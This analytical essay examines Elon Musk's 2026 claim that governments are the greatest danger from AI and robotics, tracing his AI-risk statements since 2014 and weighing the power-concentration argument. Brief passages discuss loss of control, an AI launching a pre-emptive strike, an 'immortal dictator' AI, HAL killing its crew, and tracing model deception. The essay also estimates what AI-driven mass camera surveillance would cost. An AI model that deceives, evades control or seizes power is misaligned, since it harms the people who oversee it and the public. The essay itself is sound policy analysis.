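# Musk's claim that governments are the greatest danger from AI and robotics

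## What Musk said in the February 2026 interview

Elon Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, and he founded the artificial intelligence company xAI. On 5 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, released a long interview with him. Near the end, Musk said government was perhaps the biggest danger of AI and robotics, because a government could use them to suppress its own population.

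Published versions of Musk's wording differ. *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, the edited transcript on Patel's website, has "I think maybe the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong is government." The transcript from Collison's interview series, Cheeky Pint, has the same sentence. Patel also cut the passage into a short clip, and *The Biggest AI Risk is from Government*, a page of quotations from that clip, has Musk opening with "Probably the biggest danger of AI is government."

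Both versions seem to come from one sentence in which Musk corrected himself. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026), a timestamped machine transcript of the audio, he starts at 2:34:01 with "probably the biggest danger of AI" and then changes it to "maybe the biggest danger" of AI and robotics going wrong. The edited transcripts keep the second attempt, while the quotation from the clip joins the first attempt to the end of the sentence. "May be the biggest danger" is the fairer paraphrase because "maybe" was his second thought, although he didn't hedge his next sentence, that people who worry about corporations should worry "the most" about government.

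The exchange about government takes up about six minutes of a 170-minute interview, most of which was about data centres in orbit, robots, chips and how to run a company. Musk made his argument in a few sentences over a pint, and he skipped several steps that a written argument would need.

### Musk's companies and his months in government

Patel assumes in his questions that the listener knows what Musk owns. SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. xAI makes Grok, an AI model that many people know as the chatbot on X, Musk's social network. The two companies merged in early February 2026. KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It*, borrowing a phrase from the New York Times, called the merged company "the most valuable private company on earth".

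Musk told his interviewers that Grok would direct Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. To build a factory, for example, Grok would organise the robots and give each its tasks. The robots could then make more robots. He planned to put at least 10,000 of them, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, into an "Optimus Academy" where they would practise. This is why the conversation about government kept treating AI and robotics together. A model can read messages or pick out names, but someone still has to go to people's homes, and the robots Musk hopes to sell could do that too.

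Governments are already among Musk's customers. KQED put his companies' government contracts in the billions of dollars, and The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* lists xAI among the firms that earn money from military AI contracts. Governments also depend on him. In The New Yorker's *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (2024), American and Ukrainian officials said they believed SpaceX had cut off Starlink in parts of Ukraine during the war by geofencing, which blocks a service within a set area. A senior American defence official recalled that the Pentagon could not accuse Musk of breaking a contract and had to negotiate one so that he could not suddenly decide to stop the service.

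Musk had also worked in government. In 2025 he led DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump created to cut federal spending, and he had left Washington by the end of May. That September, in The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), he called the experience "a hell of a side quest" and said the government was basically unfixable. In December, in The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), he explained why he would not do it again. His view had not softened much by October 2026. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that he told the writer Walter Isaacson that month that there had been no way to solve the deficit from within the government. *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026) reports that he did admit in the same conversation that he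 had got carried away.

Musk and Patel spent the twelve minutes of the February interview just before the exchange about AI and government discussing DOGE. Musk complained that officials cannot cut even obvious fraud, because whoever loses a payment comes back with a heart-rending story. He put the fraud at roughly half a trillion dollars. Patel responded with an inspector general's estimate of about $70 billion over seven years for Social Security, the federal pension system. Musk then argued that the federal government spends $7.5 trillion a year and nobody would call it more than 90 per cent efficient, so at least $750 billion must be waste and fraud. Patel thought this was a strange way to arrive at a number, and it is, because it assumes what they were disputing.

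In this part of the interview, Musk described the government as careless and slow, "a bunch of anachronistic computers that are just sending payments". A few minutes later, he said it might suppress a whole population. Both descriptions could be true if AI and robots supply the competence that Musk thinks officials lack, but he never said so.

### The exchange, question by question

Patel began by saying that governments will want to use Grok, Optimus and the products of every rival firm, and asked what private companies should be willing to give them. He asked whether a model should do whatever a government with a contract asks, or whether Grok should be able to refuse, even when the request comes from the military.

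The interviewer had asked what a supplier should do. Musk responded by talking about the customer, government, which he called the biggest danger because "government is just the biggest corporation with a monopoly on violence". He found it odd that people think corporations are bad and government is good, when government is "simply the biggest and worst corporation".

Musk also called government a corporation "in the limit" in this reply, a phrase from mathematics and physics for what happens when a quantity is pushed to its extreme. By this reasoning, a corporation that grew without end would become a government. The "monopoly on violence" he also referred to is the sociologist Max Weber's mark of a state, which alone may rightfully use physical force in its territory or authorise others to use it. A company that is owed money, for example, has to go to court, and the court sends the bailiffs.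 Musk argued that a person who fears corporations for their size and power has more reason to fear government, which is bigger than all of them and may also lock people up.

Musk made this argument before he applied it to AI. Popik, in *Government is a corporation in the limit*, traced the line to three appearances in 2021: Joe Rogan's podcast, a bitcoin event and a *Wall Street Journal* conference. At the conference, Musk explained it more fully than he did in 2026. He said that government has no competition, cannot really go bankrupt, leaves people with "no recourse" and is the only corporation that the law allows to do violence. He used these points in 2021 to question giving government more money, and in 2026 he used the same premise to argue about suppression. Competition and bankruptcy matter a good deal to whether an organization spends money well, but the argument about suppression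 has to rest almost entirely on the monopoly on violence.

Nobody in the February interview raised the obvious objection that citizens can vote out a government, while most people have no say in who runs a company. Musk seems to have had a reply in 2021. According to a listener quoted in Popik's collection, he told Rogan that people have more influence over who runs General Electric than over who becomes president. That may be true for a large shareholder, but it is hard to see how it is true for anyone else.

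Musk then said, "Corporations have better morality than the government." He gave no reason for this. The closest he came was his earlier remark that a company fights fraud because fraud eats into its earnings, while the government "just prints more money". But how carefully an organisation guards its own money is little evidence of how it treats people. The claim also goes further than the rest of his argument. The state's monopoly on violence supports the claim that corporations are weaker than states, which makes them safer only as long as they stay weak. It doesn't support the claim that they are morally better, which would give a case for trusting them with powerful AI.

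Patel asked Musk how he, as the man building the technology, would prevent suppression. His answer was limited government, meaning a state whose constitution restricts its powers and divides them among branches that check one another. He said the US Constitution exists to do this, and that with limited powers "you're probably going to have a better outcome" than with more government. Collison asked whether every government would have robots. Musk said he did not know. He guessed that AI would eventually far exceed the sum of human intelligence and that robots would far outnumber people, but said the path there was very difficult to predict. I think Collison's question was the hardest in the passage for anyone relying on limited government, because the governments most likely to turn robots on their people tend to be the ones that no working constitution restrains.

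Patel then suggested that Musk himself could write a policy on what governments may not do with Optimus. Musk had recently posted that Grok should have a moral constitution, and limits on governments could go in there. Many AI developers already have a roughly similar document, a usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product. Musk replied that if politicians pass a law and can enforce it, "then it's hard to not do that law", and returned to limited government, with "crosschecks" between the executive, the legislature and the courts. In the machine transcript from the Dwarkesh Podcast, his reply begins "I mean yeah, we can do", and then breaks off. The edited transcripts omit those words, which might signal partial agreement, but he didn't finish the thought.

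Patel had asked about customers and contracts, but Musk answered about laws, and a company can refuse a contract term without breaking any law. The best defense of his answer is that it follows from his premise. If the state has a monopoly on violence, a company's policy lasts only as long as the state tolerates it, so lasting protection has to come from limits on the state. That is still no reason to go without a policy, because a company could use one to refuse any request that no statute backs. If the officials in The New Yorker's account were right about the geofencing, SpaceX had already restricted where an army could use its service. Musk's view that corporations are more moral than governments might also give him a reason to want a written policy.

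Patel pressed Musk again, saying that at some point the limits would come from him. Musk asked, "You think I'll be the boss of the government?" Patel replied that SpaceX was already "the necessary contractor" for satellites the government cares about, and that Musk was building technology that could give him the same position in other industries. Patel said Musk could announce that his companies would never help to suppress classical liberalism, the tradition of individual freedom under law. Musk promised to do his best to ensure that anything he controls "maximizes the good outcome for humanity", and added that he was "pro human". He had not committed Grok or Optimus to refusing anything when the conversation moved on to the design of chips for space.

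Patel's last question was about what researchers call power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. A ruler with robot police would be one example, and the owner of machines that a government cannot do without could be another. Musk responded to the second possibility with an assurance about his own intentions, though he would not accept such an assurance from a president.

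### Two different fears of the state

Musk voiced two distinct fears about government within about two minutes. The first, which he raised before Patel asked about Grok, was that the state "might stamp out our progress in AI and robotics" and keep people from settling other planets if America were to "descend into, say, communism" or if the state became extremely oppressive in some other way. The second was that government could "use AI and robotics to suppress the population". Patel linked the two by asking how "this concern" should affect what companies give to governments.

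The first fear is that the state will do too little with AI or stop anyone else from using it, and the second is that the state will do far too much with it. A government that invested heavily in AI companies and bought everything they made would remove the first fear but give good reason for the second. A law barring the police from using AI to track people would ease the second fear but wouldn't help a company waiting for a data centre permit.

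Limited government sounds like a cure for both because it can mean a state with less power over companies or one with less power over citizens. Musk's later proposals have been about companies. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he suggested that competing developers check one another's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort. That would limit officials' involvement with the labs, but it would not stop an agency from buying a finished model and using it against the public.

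Both fears also assume that people stay in charge of the machines. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for a future in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Much earlier in the interview, Musk had said that he did not think humans would be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objected that the warning about government "does not make sense in the same world" as that belief.

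## Musk's warnings about AI from 2014 to 2025

Mowshowitz's objection applies to much more than one interview. For years, Musk has believed both that people will misuse AI and that nobody will be able to control it. At different times he has named the machine, Google, a small group of people and rival states as the danger. Until 2024 he was more consistent about the remedy, usually proposing a public body that would monitor AI companies and, if necessary, make them slow down. What he feared in each warning, and whom he wanted to prevent it, help show how far he had moved by February 2026.

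### From the demon to OpenAI, 2014 to 2016

In October 2014, Musk told students at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He compared its builders to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. According to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he also said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", so that people would not do something very foolish. In this talk, Musk described the danger as AI itself, built by overconfident people rather than tyrants, and he wanted governments to restrain them.

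He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had also raised the matter with President Obama in person, according to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018). In 2026 he testified that he focused harder on AI after meetings with Obama and with Google had not addressed its risks, as Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports.

Musk gave that testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI developer he co-founded as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he traced its origin to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page thought that would be fine as long as the AI survived. Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people, by Musk's account. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google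 would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

Musk gave this account eleven years later, as a plaintiff who needed the court to believe in a founding mission. But emails from the time, made public through the lawsuit, support its main point. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Musk's own draft of the launch announcement said the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated". A few months later he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

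By 2015 Musk already feared that a company would concentrate power, and his remedy was to create a second laboratory, OpenAI. Altman proposed publishing a letter about regulation once the laboratory was running, and Musk agreed, but the main safeguard was to spread the technology among many people so that nobody had all of it. That safeguard depended on OpenAI staying different from Google, and by 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about which of them would control it.

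At a 2016 conference run by the technology site Recode, Musk described a future in which people live under the despotic rule of a superintelligent computer "or the people controlling the computer" (Fortune, 2017). He didn't say whether those people would be executives or officials, but executives seem more likely given how much he was worrying about DeepMind that year.

### Asking governments to step in, summer 2017

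Musk made his fullest case for regulation to US state governors on 15 July 2017. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought they would eventually do everything better than people, but he wanted to discuss the danger of AI first. In the transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he calls AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and gives two reasons why governments should act early.

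One reason was that regulation normally comes after harm. Bad things happen, he said, the public protests, and years later a government sets up an agency, despite opposition from companies that dislike being told what to do. Society can live with that delay for car accidents or faulty drugs, which hurt some people but don't destroy society. Musk thought that with AI, a government that waited for the harm would act too late.

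His other reason was competition. He argued that a company whose rival is building AI has to build it too or the rival will "crush" it, and that its shareholders will want to know why it isn't going faster. No company can slow down alone, even if everyone who runs it is worried, so regulators have to tell all of them at once that "you all need to really pause and make sure this is safe". Musk added that he opposed over-regulation, but that even extreme libertarians want somebody to oversee aircraft manufacturers.

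This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with what Musk said in 2026. An order to pause works on every company only because the state can enforce it. In 2017, Musk wanted to use the state's monopoly on violence, which he later gave as the reason to fear government most.

He soon softened the request. After Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, criticised the speech, Musk said on a call with Tesla investors in early August that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks in full. Musk distinguished "insight" from "oversight", saying that a government should first understand what AI developers are doing and only then decide which rules public safety requires. He said public well-being was part of a government's mandate.

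Later that month, he signed a letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists about 110 signatories, nearly all founders of AI and robotics companies, including two of DeepMind's. The signatories feared an arms race and wars that would move faster than people could follow. They also warned of weapons that "despots and terrorists use against innocent populations" and of weapons that hackers might take over.

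A despot is a ruler, so this letter is an early statement, signed by Musk, that a government could turn AI and robots on civilians. It is weaker evidence of his own priorities than a speech would be, because so many people had to agree on the wording and the same sentence also mentions terrorists and hackers. The signatories also asked the governments that belong to the weapons convention to find a way to protect everyone, and regretted that the first meeting of its expert group had been cancelled because some of those governments hadn't paid their dues.

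### The posts of 4 September 2017

Two weeks later, on the morning of U.S. Labor Day, Musk posted a series of tweets that come closer to the February 2026 claim than anything else he said in those years. People usually quote only one or two of them, which changes their meaning.

Musk was reacting to Vladimir Putin, who had said that whichever country led in AI would become "the ruler of the world" (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*). Musk shared a news story about the speech with the words "It begins". In posts that followed, reproduced by the Irish News, he wrote that China and Russia would compete, soon joined by every country with strong computer science. He thought competition for AI superiority between nations was the "most likely cause of WW3".

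Another user, Andrew Kemendo, founder of the technology company Pair, disagreed. He argued that governments are bad at AI and that the winner would be "a corporation that builds a military", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Musk replied that governments "don't need to follow normal laws" and would obtain companies' AI "at gunpoint, if necessary".

When someone else said this would be an automated world war, Musk added that an AI might start it instead of a country's leaders, if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. North Korea was in the news for its nuclear programme, but Musk thought it should be low on the list of worries, because launching a missile would be suicide for its leaders and it had no allies who would draw the rest of the world into a war.

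In context, the "gunpoint" post is a prediction about who ends up with the technology. Kemendo thought the better engineers would win, but Musk thought a lead in engineering would not help a company once a state decided to take its work by force. Both the post and his 2026 argument rest on the state's monopoly on violence. Musk dismissed Kemendo's idea of a company with its own army, as he did Patel's similar suggestion that the limits on governments might one day come from Musk.

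In 2017, though, Musk feared that states would fight one another, while in 2026 he feared that a state would suppress its own population. Limited government is at best a partial answer to the earlier fear, because a country with honest courts and a strong legislature can still race its rivals to build better weapons, and its voters may well demand that it does.

The post also raises a problem for Musk's later remedy, because if governments don't need to follow normal laws, it is not obvious why a constitution would restrain them. Musk could answer that governments write normal laws for other people, while a constitution is written for governments. That may be what he believes, but he was more pessimistic about the rule of law in 2017, when he expected officials to take a company's software at gunpoint, than when he recommended the US Constitution to Patel.

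Read in order, the posts also suggest an answer to Mowshowitz that Musk did not give in February 2026. In that scenario, states compete for AI, take it from the companies that made it and connect it to their weapons, and then the AI decides to strike first. Government is dangerous because it is the most likely to give an AI control of weapons. Musk never connected the posts this way, and he may only have been replying to strangers on a holiday. But someone who believed in this scenario could fear both the state and a loss of control over AI without contradicting himself.

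### Dictators and referees, 2018 to 2021

Musk kept asking for a regulator after the "gunpoint" post. At the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2018, he said AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and that nobody would let people build nuclear warheads just because they wanted to. He said he did not normally advocate regulation, according to Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*. According to the festival's own account, he asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight", the same sequence he had described to Tesla's investors.

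A month later, Musk used the phrase "immortal dictator" in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* gives a fuller quotation, in which the dictator is an AI rather than a government. Musk said that "one company or a small group of people" might take over the world by developing a godlike superintelligence. An evil human dictator eventually dies, he said, but an AI would live forever and nobody could escape it. The AI would not need to be evil, he added, just as people who build a road through an anthill don't hate ants. He went from power concentration to loss of control within a few sentences and did not explain how one leads to the other, or why the small group would lose control of the AI it had built.

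Musk's September 2018 conversation with Rogan is probably the most revealing of these. In the transcript from The Singju Post, he says AI worries him less than it used to, mostly because he has become fatalistic. He says it will "definitely" end up outside human control, which is "not necessarily bad". He then says that people will use AI as a weapon, and that their using it against each other is the most likely danger on the "on-ramp to serious AI".

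This outlines the position Musk took in February 2026, more than seven years later. He considered human misuse the more likely danger in the early period, while AI is still a tool, with loss of control coming later. However, he said "humans" and did not single out governments. If he still thinks in these two stages, Mowshowitz's charge of inconsistency is much weaker. The remaining question is how long the first stage lasts, and in 2026 Musk was predicting very fast progress.

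He also told Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that "this was futile". He complained that government acts too late. After a new technology kills people, he said, there are investigations, then a committee, then rulemaking, and only then regulation. The car industry held off seat belts for more than a decade, and he argued that AI would not allow ten years. In 2018, then, Musk wanted government to be faster and stronger, and the slow, easily obstructed government he described is hard to see as the greatest danger.

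He said so again in 2019 to Lex Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he complained that a great deal of money goes into AI and too little into AI safety. He asked for a government agency to oversee anything related to AI, as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, and said it should be "a government referee" serving the public interest. His examples of bad actors were again companies, namely tobacco firms and the car makers who said nobody would buy a car with seat belts. He called it "pernicious" when an industry achieves regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

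Corporate Crime Reporter's undated *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes a later conversation, apparently the February 2021 episode, in which Rogan pressed Musk on this. Musk again wanted an agency like the FAA or the FDA, and Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job. Musk conceded that industries do capture government agencies, but said they were more likely to capture a body they run themselves. He said somebody has to tell Facebook, Google or Tesla when something is not okay, or at least report to the public, because "otherwise the inmates are running the asylum."

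If the date is right, this was the same episode in which Musk called government a corporation in the limit. He evidently held that view while still wanting the government to police AI. He thought then that government should be "the referee on the field" and that trouble starts when it becomes a player, or when referees outnumber players, as he thought they did in California. He repeated the comparison that December at the *Wall Street Journal* conference, where, according to TheBlaze, he said "we should minimize what the government does" but still wanted a referee.

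The distinction between government as referee and government as player explains much of the 2026 claim. A government that buys Grok and a fleet of Optimus robots is a player. Musk had objected for years to governments taking that role, and AI gives him a more frightening example. His 2026 claim no longer includes the government's role as referee.

### From the pause letter to "unfixable", 2023 to 2025

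On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk was among the best known of its more than 30,000 signatories. The signatories feared a race between laboratories, as Musk had in 2017, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter was published.

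In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Musk told reporters there that he wanted an independent referee who could observe the leading AI companies and raise the alarm. This was a modest request, close to the "insight" he had asked for in 2017. By then he owned one of the companies the referee would observe.

In March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 per cent, and said he probably agreed on this with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. He thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. His estimate was a guess, for which he offered no calculation, and he didn't give a comparable one for the risk of governments suppressing people.

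The last big test of Musk's belief in regulation came in August 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them if they caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Musk had complained in 2021 that California was overregulated, with more referees than players, but he wrote that the state should probably pass the bill. He called it a tough call that would upset some people, and said he had favoured AI regulation for more than 20 years. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

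Musk's tone about government then changed. On Rogan's podcast in February 2025, while leading DOGE, he put the chance of annihilation by AI at 20 per cent and called Social Security "the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time". In September, he told the All-In podcast that government was basically unfixable. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that interest payments on the national debt had passed the defence budget and that "if AI and robots don't solve our national debt, we're toast". Five months later, he described AI and robots as the tools of an oppressive state.

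| When and where | What Musk feared | Whom he wanted to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014, MIT | AI that its makers cannot control | National and international regulators |
| December 2015, founding of OpenAI | Google alone holding advanced AI | A rival nonprofit laboratory |
| July 2017, US governors | AI, and companies racing to build it | Regulators who could make every company pause |
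| August 2017, letter to the UN | Autonomous weapons used by despots, terrorists or hackers | The states in the weapons convention |
| 4 September 2017, Twitter | States competing for AI, or an AI that strikes first | Nobody |
| April 2018, documentary | A company or small group, then an immortal AI | Nobody in the film; public oversight in his posts |
| September 2018, Rogan | People using AI against each other, then loss of control | Regulators, though he had lost hope in them |
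| 2019, Fridman | AI as a danger to the public | A government AI agency |
| March 2023, pause letter | Laboratories racing past GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they refused |
| November 2023, UK summit | AI companies that nobody independent observes | An independent referee |
| August 2024, SB 1047 | AI as a risk to the public | The state of California |
| September 2025, All-In | A government that cannot fix its debt | AI and robots |
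| February 2026, Patel and Collison | A government that uses AI and robots to suppress people | Limited government |

### What changed in February 2026

Musk had feared what states might do with AI since at least 2017, and he had already called government the biggest corporation in 2021. But he now ranked government first among the dangers and no longer looked to it as the referee.

Musk's 2026 ranking can be consistent with his earlier ones. In 2014, he named AI as what he thought most threatened humanity, and in 2026 he named government as what was most likely to make AI and robotics go wrong. He had previously suggested that Google, unnamed small groups, or competition between companies could make AI go wrong. He had also named government as a possible cause since 2017, and by 2026 he ranked it first.

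The lack of outside oversight matters more. In 2017, Musk argued that companies cannot slow down by themselves because their rivals won't. Nothing he said in February 2026 answers that argument, and by then the race was faster and he was competing in it. He told Patel that developers could at least try to give a far more intelligent AI the right values. He also wanted "debuggers" that would let engineers trace a model's mistake or attempted deception back to its origin in training, and he praised the AI company Anthropic for its work on this. The companies' own staff would do these jobs, whereas in 2017 he had wanted somebody outside the companies to check that their work was safe.

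For states, Musk seems to have changed who does the oversight rather than rejected it. His "crosschecks" would have officials oversee other officials, which is the right kind of oversight if the government is the danger. But they leave nobody to oversee the companies, which he had thought necessary in every year from 2017 to 2019 and again in 2021, 2023 and 2024. The peer review between rival developers that he proposed in July 2026 is close to the industry body that he had warned Rogan was easier to capture.

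### Explanations for the change

Musk's time in government is the explanation that best fits the dates. He supported a state regulator in August 2024, worked in Washington until May 2025, called the government unfixable in September 2025 and named it as perhaps the biggest danger in February 2026. The months in between probably affected him, but he says he learned about waste, fraud and debt. The Singju Post summarises part of his December 2025 interview about DOGE as an account of how political corruption resists attempts to cut off its money. Defending a bad payment is very different from sending robots to people's homes. His work at DOGE can explain why he stopped expecting government to regulate competently, but it is harder to see how it taught him that government would oppress people efficiently. His posts from September 2017 also show that he expected officials to use force long before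 he worked with any of them.

Politics is a weaker explanation. Musk did move to the right, saying in 2022 that he had mostly voted for Democrats and would now vote Republican, and endorsing Donald Trump in July 2024. But he was already comparing government to a monopolistic corporation in 2021, and he backed SB 1047 six weeks after endorsing a candidate whose party had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety. A grudge against Trump, with whom he quarrelled publicly in June 2025, doesn't fit well either, because he told Patel in the February interview that getting Trump elected had been good for civilisation. His politics do show in his examples. The oppressive state he imagined was communist, and he said nothing about what the administration then in office might do with the same machines.

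Business interest can explain almost anything Musk has said about AI, which is a reason to be careful with that explanation. When he signed the pause letter, xAI was a few weeks old and had no model, so a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would have hurt his rivals far more than him. By February 2026, he had a frontier model, a newly merged company and, according to KQED, a stock market listing expected later that year, so a strong regulator could now hurt him. Business interest fits these dates fairly well, but Musk also supported SB 1047, which would have covered xAI once its models were expensive enough. It would also be strange for a government contractor thinking only of sales to tell the public that his customer is dangerous, as Musk did in February.

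When Musk's lawyers in the OpenAI case wanted to question an expert about the risk of extinction, the judge said it was "ironic" that their client was creating a company "in the exact space" despite those risks, Aaj News reports. Musk's critics take the company as proof that he never meant his warnings. His admirers reply that a man who thinks AI is coming anyway will want to build a safer one, which is what he and Altman told each other in 2015. The record is compatible with both views. Musk has had a financial interest in AI for nearly the whole period, so there is no long run of statements from a time when he had none to compare with the rest, and nothing he has published settles what he privately believes.

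The interviewers' questions may also partly explain the difference in Musk's answers. Patel asked him about governments, while Sandoval had asked about robots and jobs, and Fridman about existential threats. In the first hour of the February interview, before anyone had mentioned the military, Musk offered to tell Patel "how things can potentially go wrong in AI", and he did not mention government. He said that making an AI politically correct, so that it has to say things it doesn't believe, could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because its orders require it both to take them to the monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them.

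## The case that governments are the greatest danger

Musk gave Patel and Collison a conclusion and very little of the reasoning behind it. Other writers have supplied most of what he left out, some of them long before he said it. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A state, unlike a company, has a monopoly on violence.
2. Rulers cannot use that power alone. They need soldiers, police officers, officials and taxpayers, and these people can refuse.
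3. AI and robots will be able to do the work of those people at a price that governments can afford.
4. Governments will get hold of this technology, whether they build it, buy it or seize it.
5. At least one government that has it will use it to suppress its population.
6. People living under such a government would find it very hard to remove, and no other danger from AI is both as likely and as bad.
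7. So governments are the greatest danger from AI and robotics.

Musk stated the first premise and something close to the fifth, and his "gunpoint" post of 2017 covers the fourth. He said nothing about rulers needing other people or about machines replacing them. Most of the argument depends on those two steps, because without them AI is just another thing a powerful organisation can buy. He also didn't defend the sixth premise, which he needs to get from "a danger" to "the greatest danger".

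### Why rulers need other people

A government that wants to arrest everyone who went to a protest needs many people's help. Someone has to find out who was there, officials have to draw up the list, judges have to sign the warrants, and police have to make the arrests. Everyone else has to keep working and paying the taxes that fund all this. People can refuse at any of these stages, or work slowly, warn a neighbour or talk to a journalist. Edward Snowden, a contractor with access to the files, exposed overreach by the National Security Agency, and *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), by an OpenAI employee, points out that the public might never have heard about it without him.

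Sometimes a government's survival depends on whether its forces refuse to act against protesters. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed units were waiting but let the march go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens as well as they do largely because they depend on them. It suggests that this dependence, though less visible than elections, may matter more. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Tax collection relies mostly on people paying without being forced. Dictators depend less on their citizens, but they still have to staff a security service and worry about a coup or an uprising.

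AI weakens each of these dependencies, so a government can act even when people refuse to cooperate. Surveillance models can do the work of informers, who might protect friends among the people they watch. Robots and fully autonomous weapons can do the work of soldiers and police officers, who might refuse to shoot. Profits from automated production can replace taxes, so the state has less to lose when its citizens strike or emigrate. Models can also draft laws and process cases, which leaves fewer officials to object.

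Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the same argument about cruelty in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that today's autocracies are restrained because they need people to carry out their orders, and people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He worries most about too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a few people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

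The best historical evidence for this comes from what political scientists call rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income rather than on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments can act more independently of their citizens, who have less reason to take part in politics when they aren't taxed, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This evidence is suggestive, but oil money replaces only taxpayers. Oil states still need human soldiers, so they don't show what happens when a ruler needs nobody. Norway also became a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that institutions built in time can outlive the dependence on citizens that helped produce them.

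The mechanism also depends on how complete the automation is. If the robots need human mechanics, the mechanics can go on strike, and a ruler who has surveillance cameras but relies on human police still has to keep the police loyal. Even partial automation helps the ruler, because the cameras can identify disloyal officers. The machines might also refuse orders if their makers let them, which was the point of Patel's question about Grok.

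This could happen without a tyrant. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states are doing it, because it saves money and because software doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. They concede that the results might look good for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections could continue while politicians rely more and more on AI to work out what to legislate and what the law is. In their worst case, even the politicians have lost control of what the state does. This differs from Musk's fear that someone in government will deliberately use the machines, and is close to a gradual form of loss of control.

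Their account also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. But some of the technology relevant to the security services is already cheap.

### What it would cost to watch every camera

The Argument, an online magazine, draws on an essay by Hitzig to distinguish surveillance, which tracks what people do, from spying, which works out what they intend. Until recently, governments could collect much more than they could interpret, because people had to look at what was collected. A rough calculation shows how much AI changes that.

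Nobody has an exact count of the surveillance cameras in the United States. Industry analysts forecast in 2019 that there would be about 85 million by 2021, so 100 million is a reasonable round number now. If a model examined one frame from each camera every ten seconds, it would process 8,640 frames per camera per day, or about 315 trillion frames a year in total.

Models process images in small units called tokens, and developers charge by the token. If a frame takes 1,000 tokens, a year of frames comes to about 315 quadrillion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model that accepts images, processing them would cost about $31.5 billion a year. That would add about 0.4 per cent to the $7.5 trillion of yearly federal spending that Musk cited.

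The answer is very sensitive to what goes in:

| Frames from each camera | Price per million tokens | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One a minute | $0.10 | $5.3 billion |
| One every ten seconds | $0.10 | $31.5 billion |
| One a second | $0.10 | $315 billion |
| One every ten seconds | $3.00 | $946 billion |
| One every ten seconds | $0.01 | $3.2 billion |

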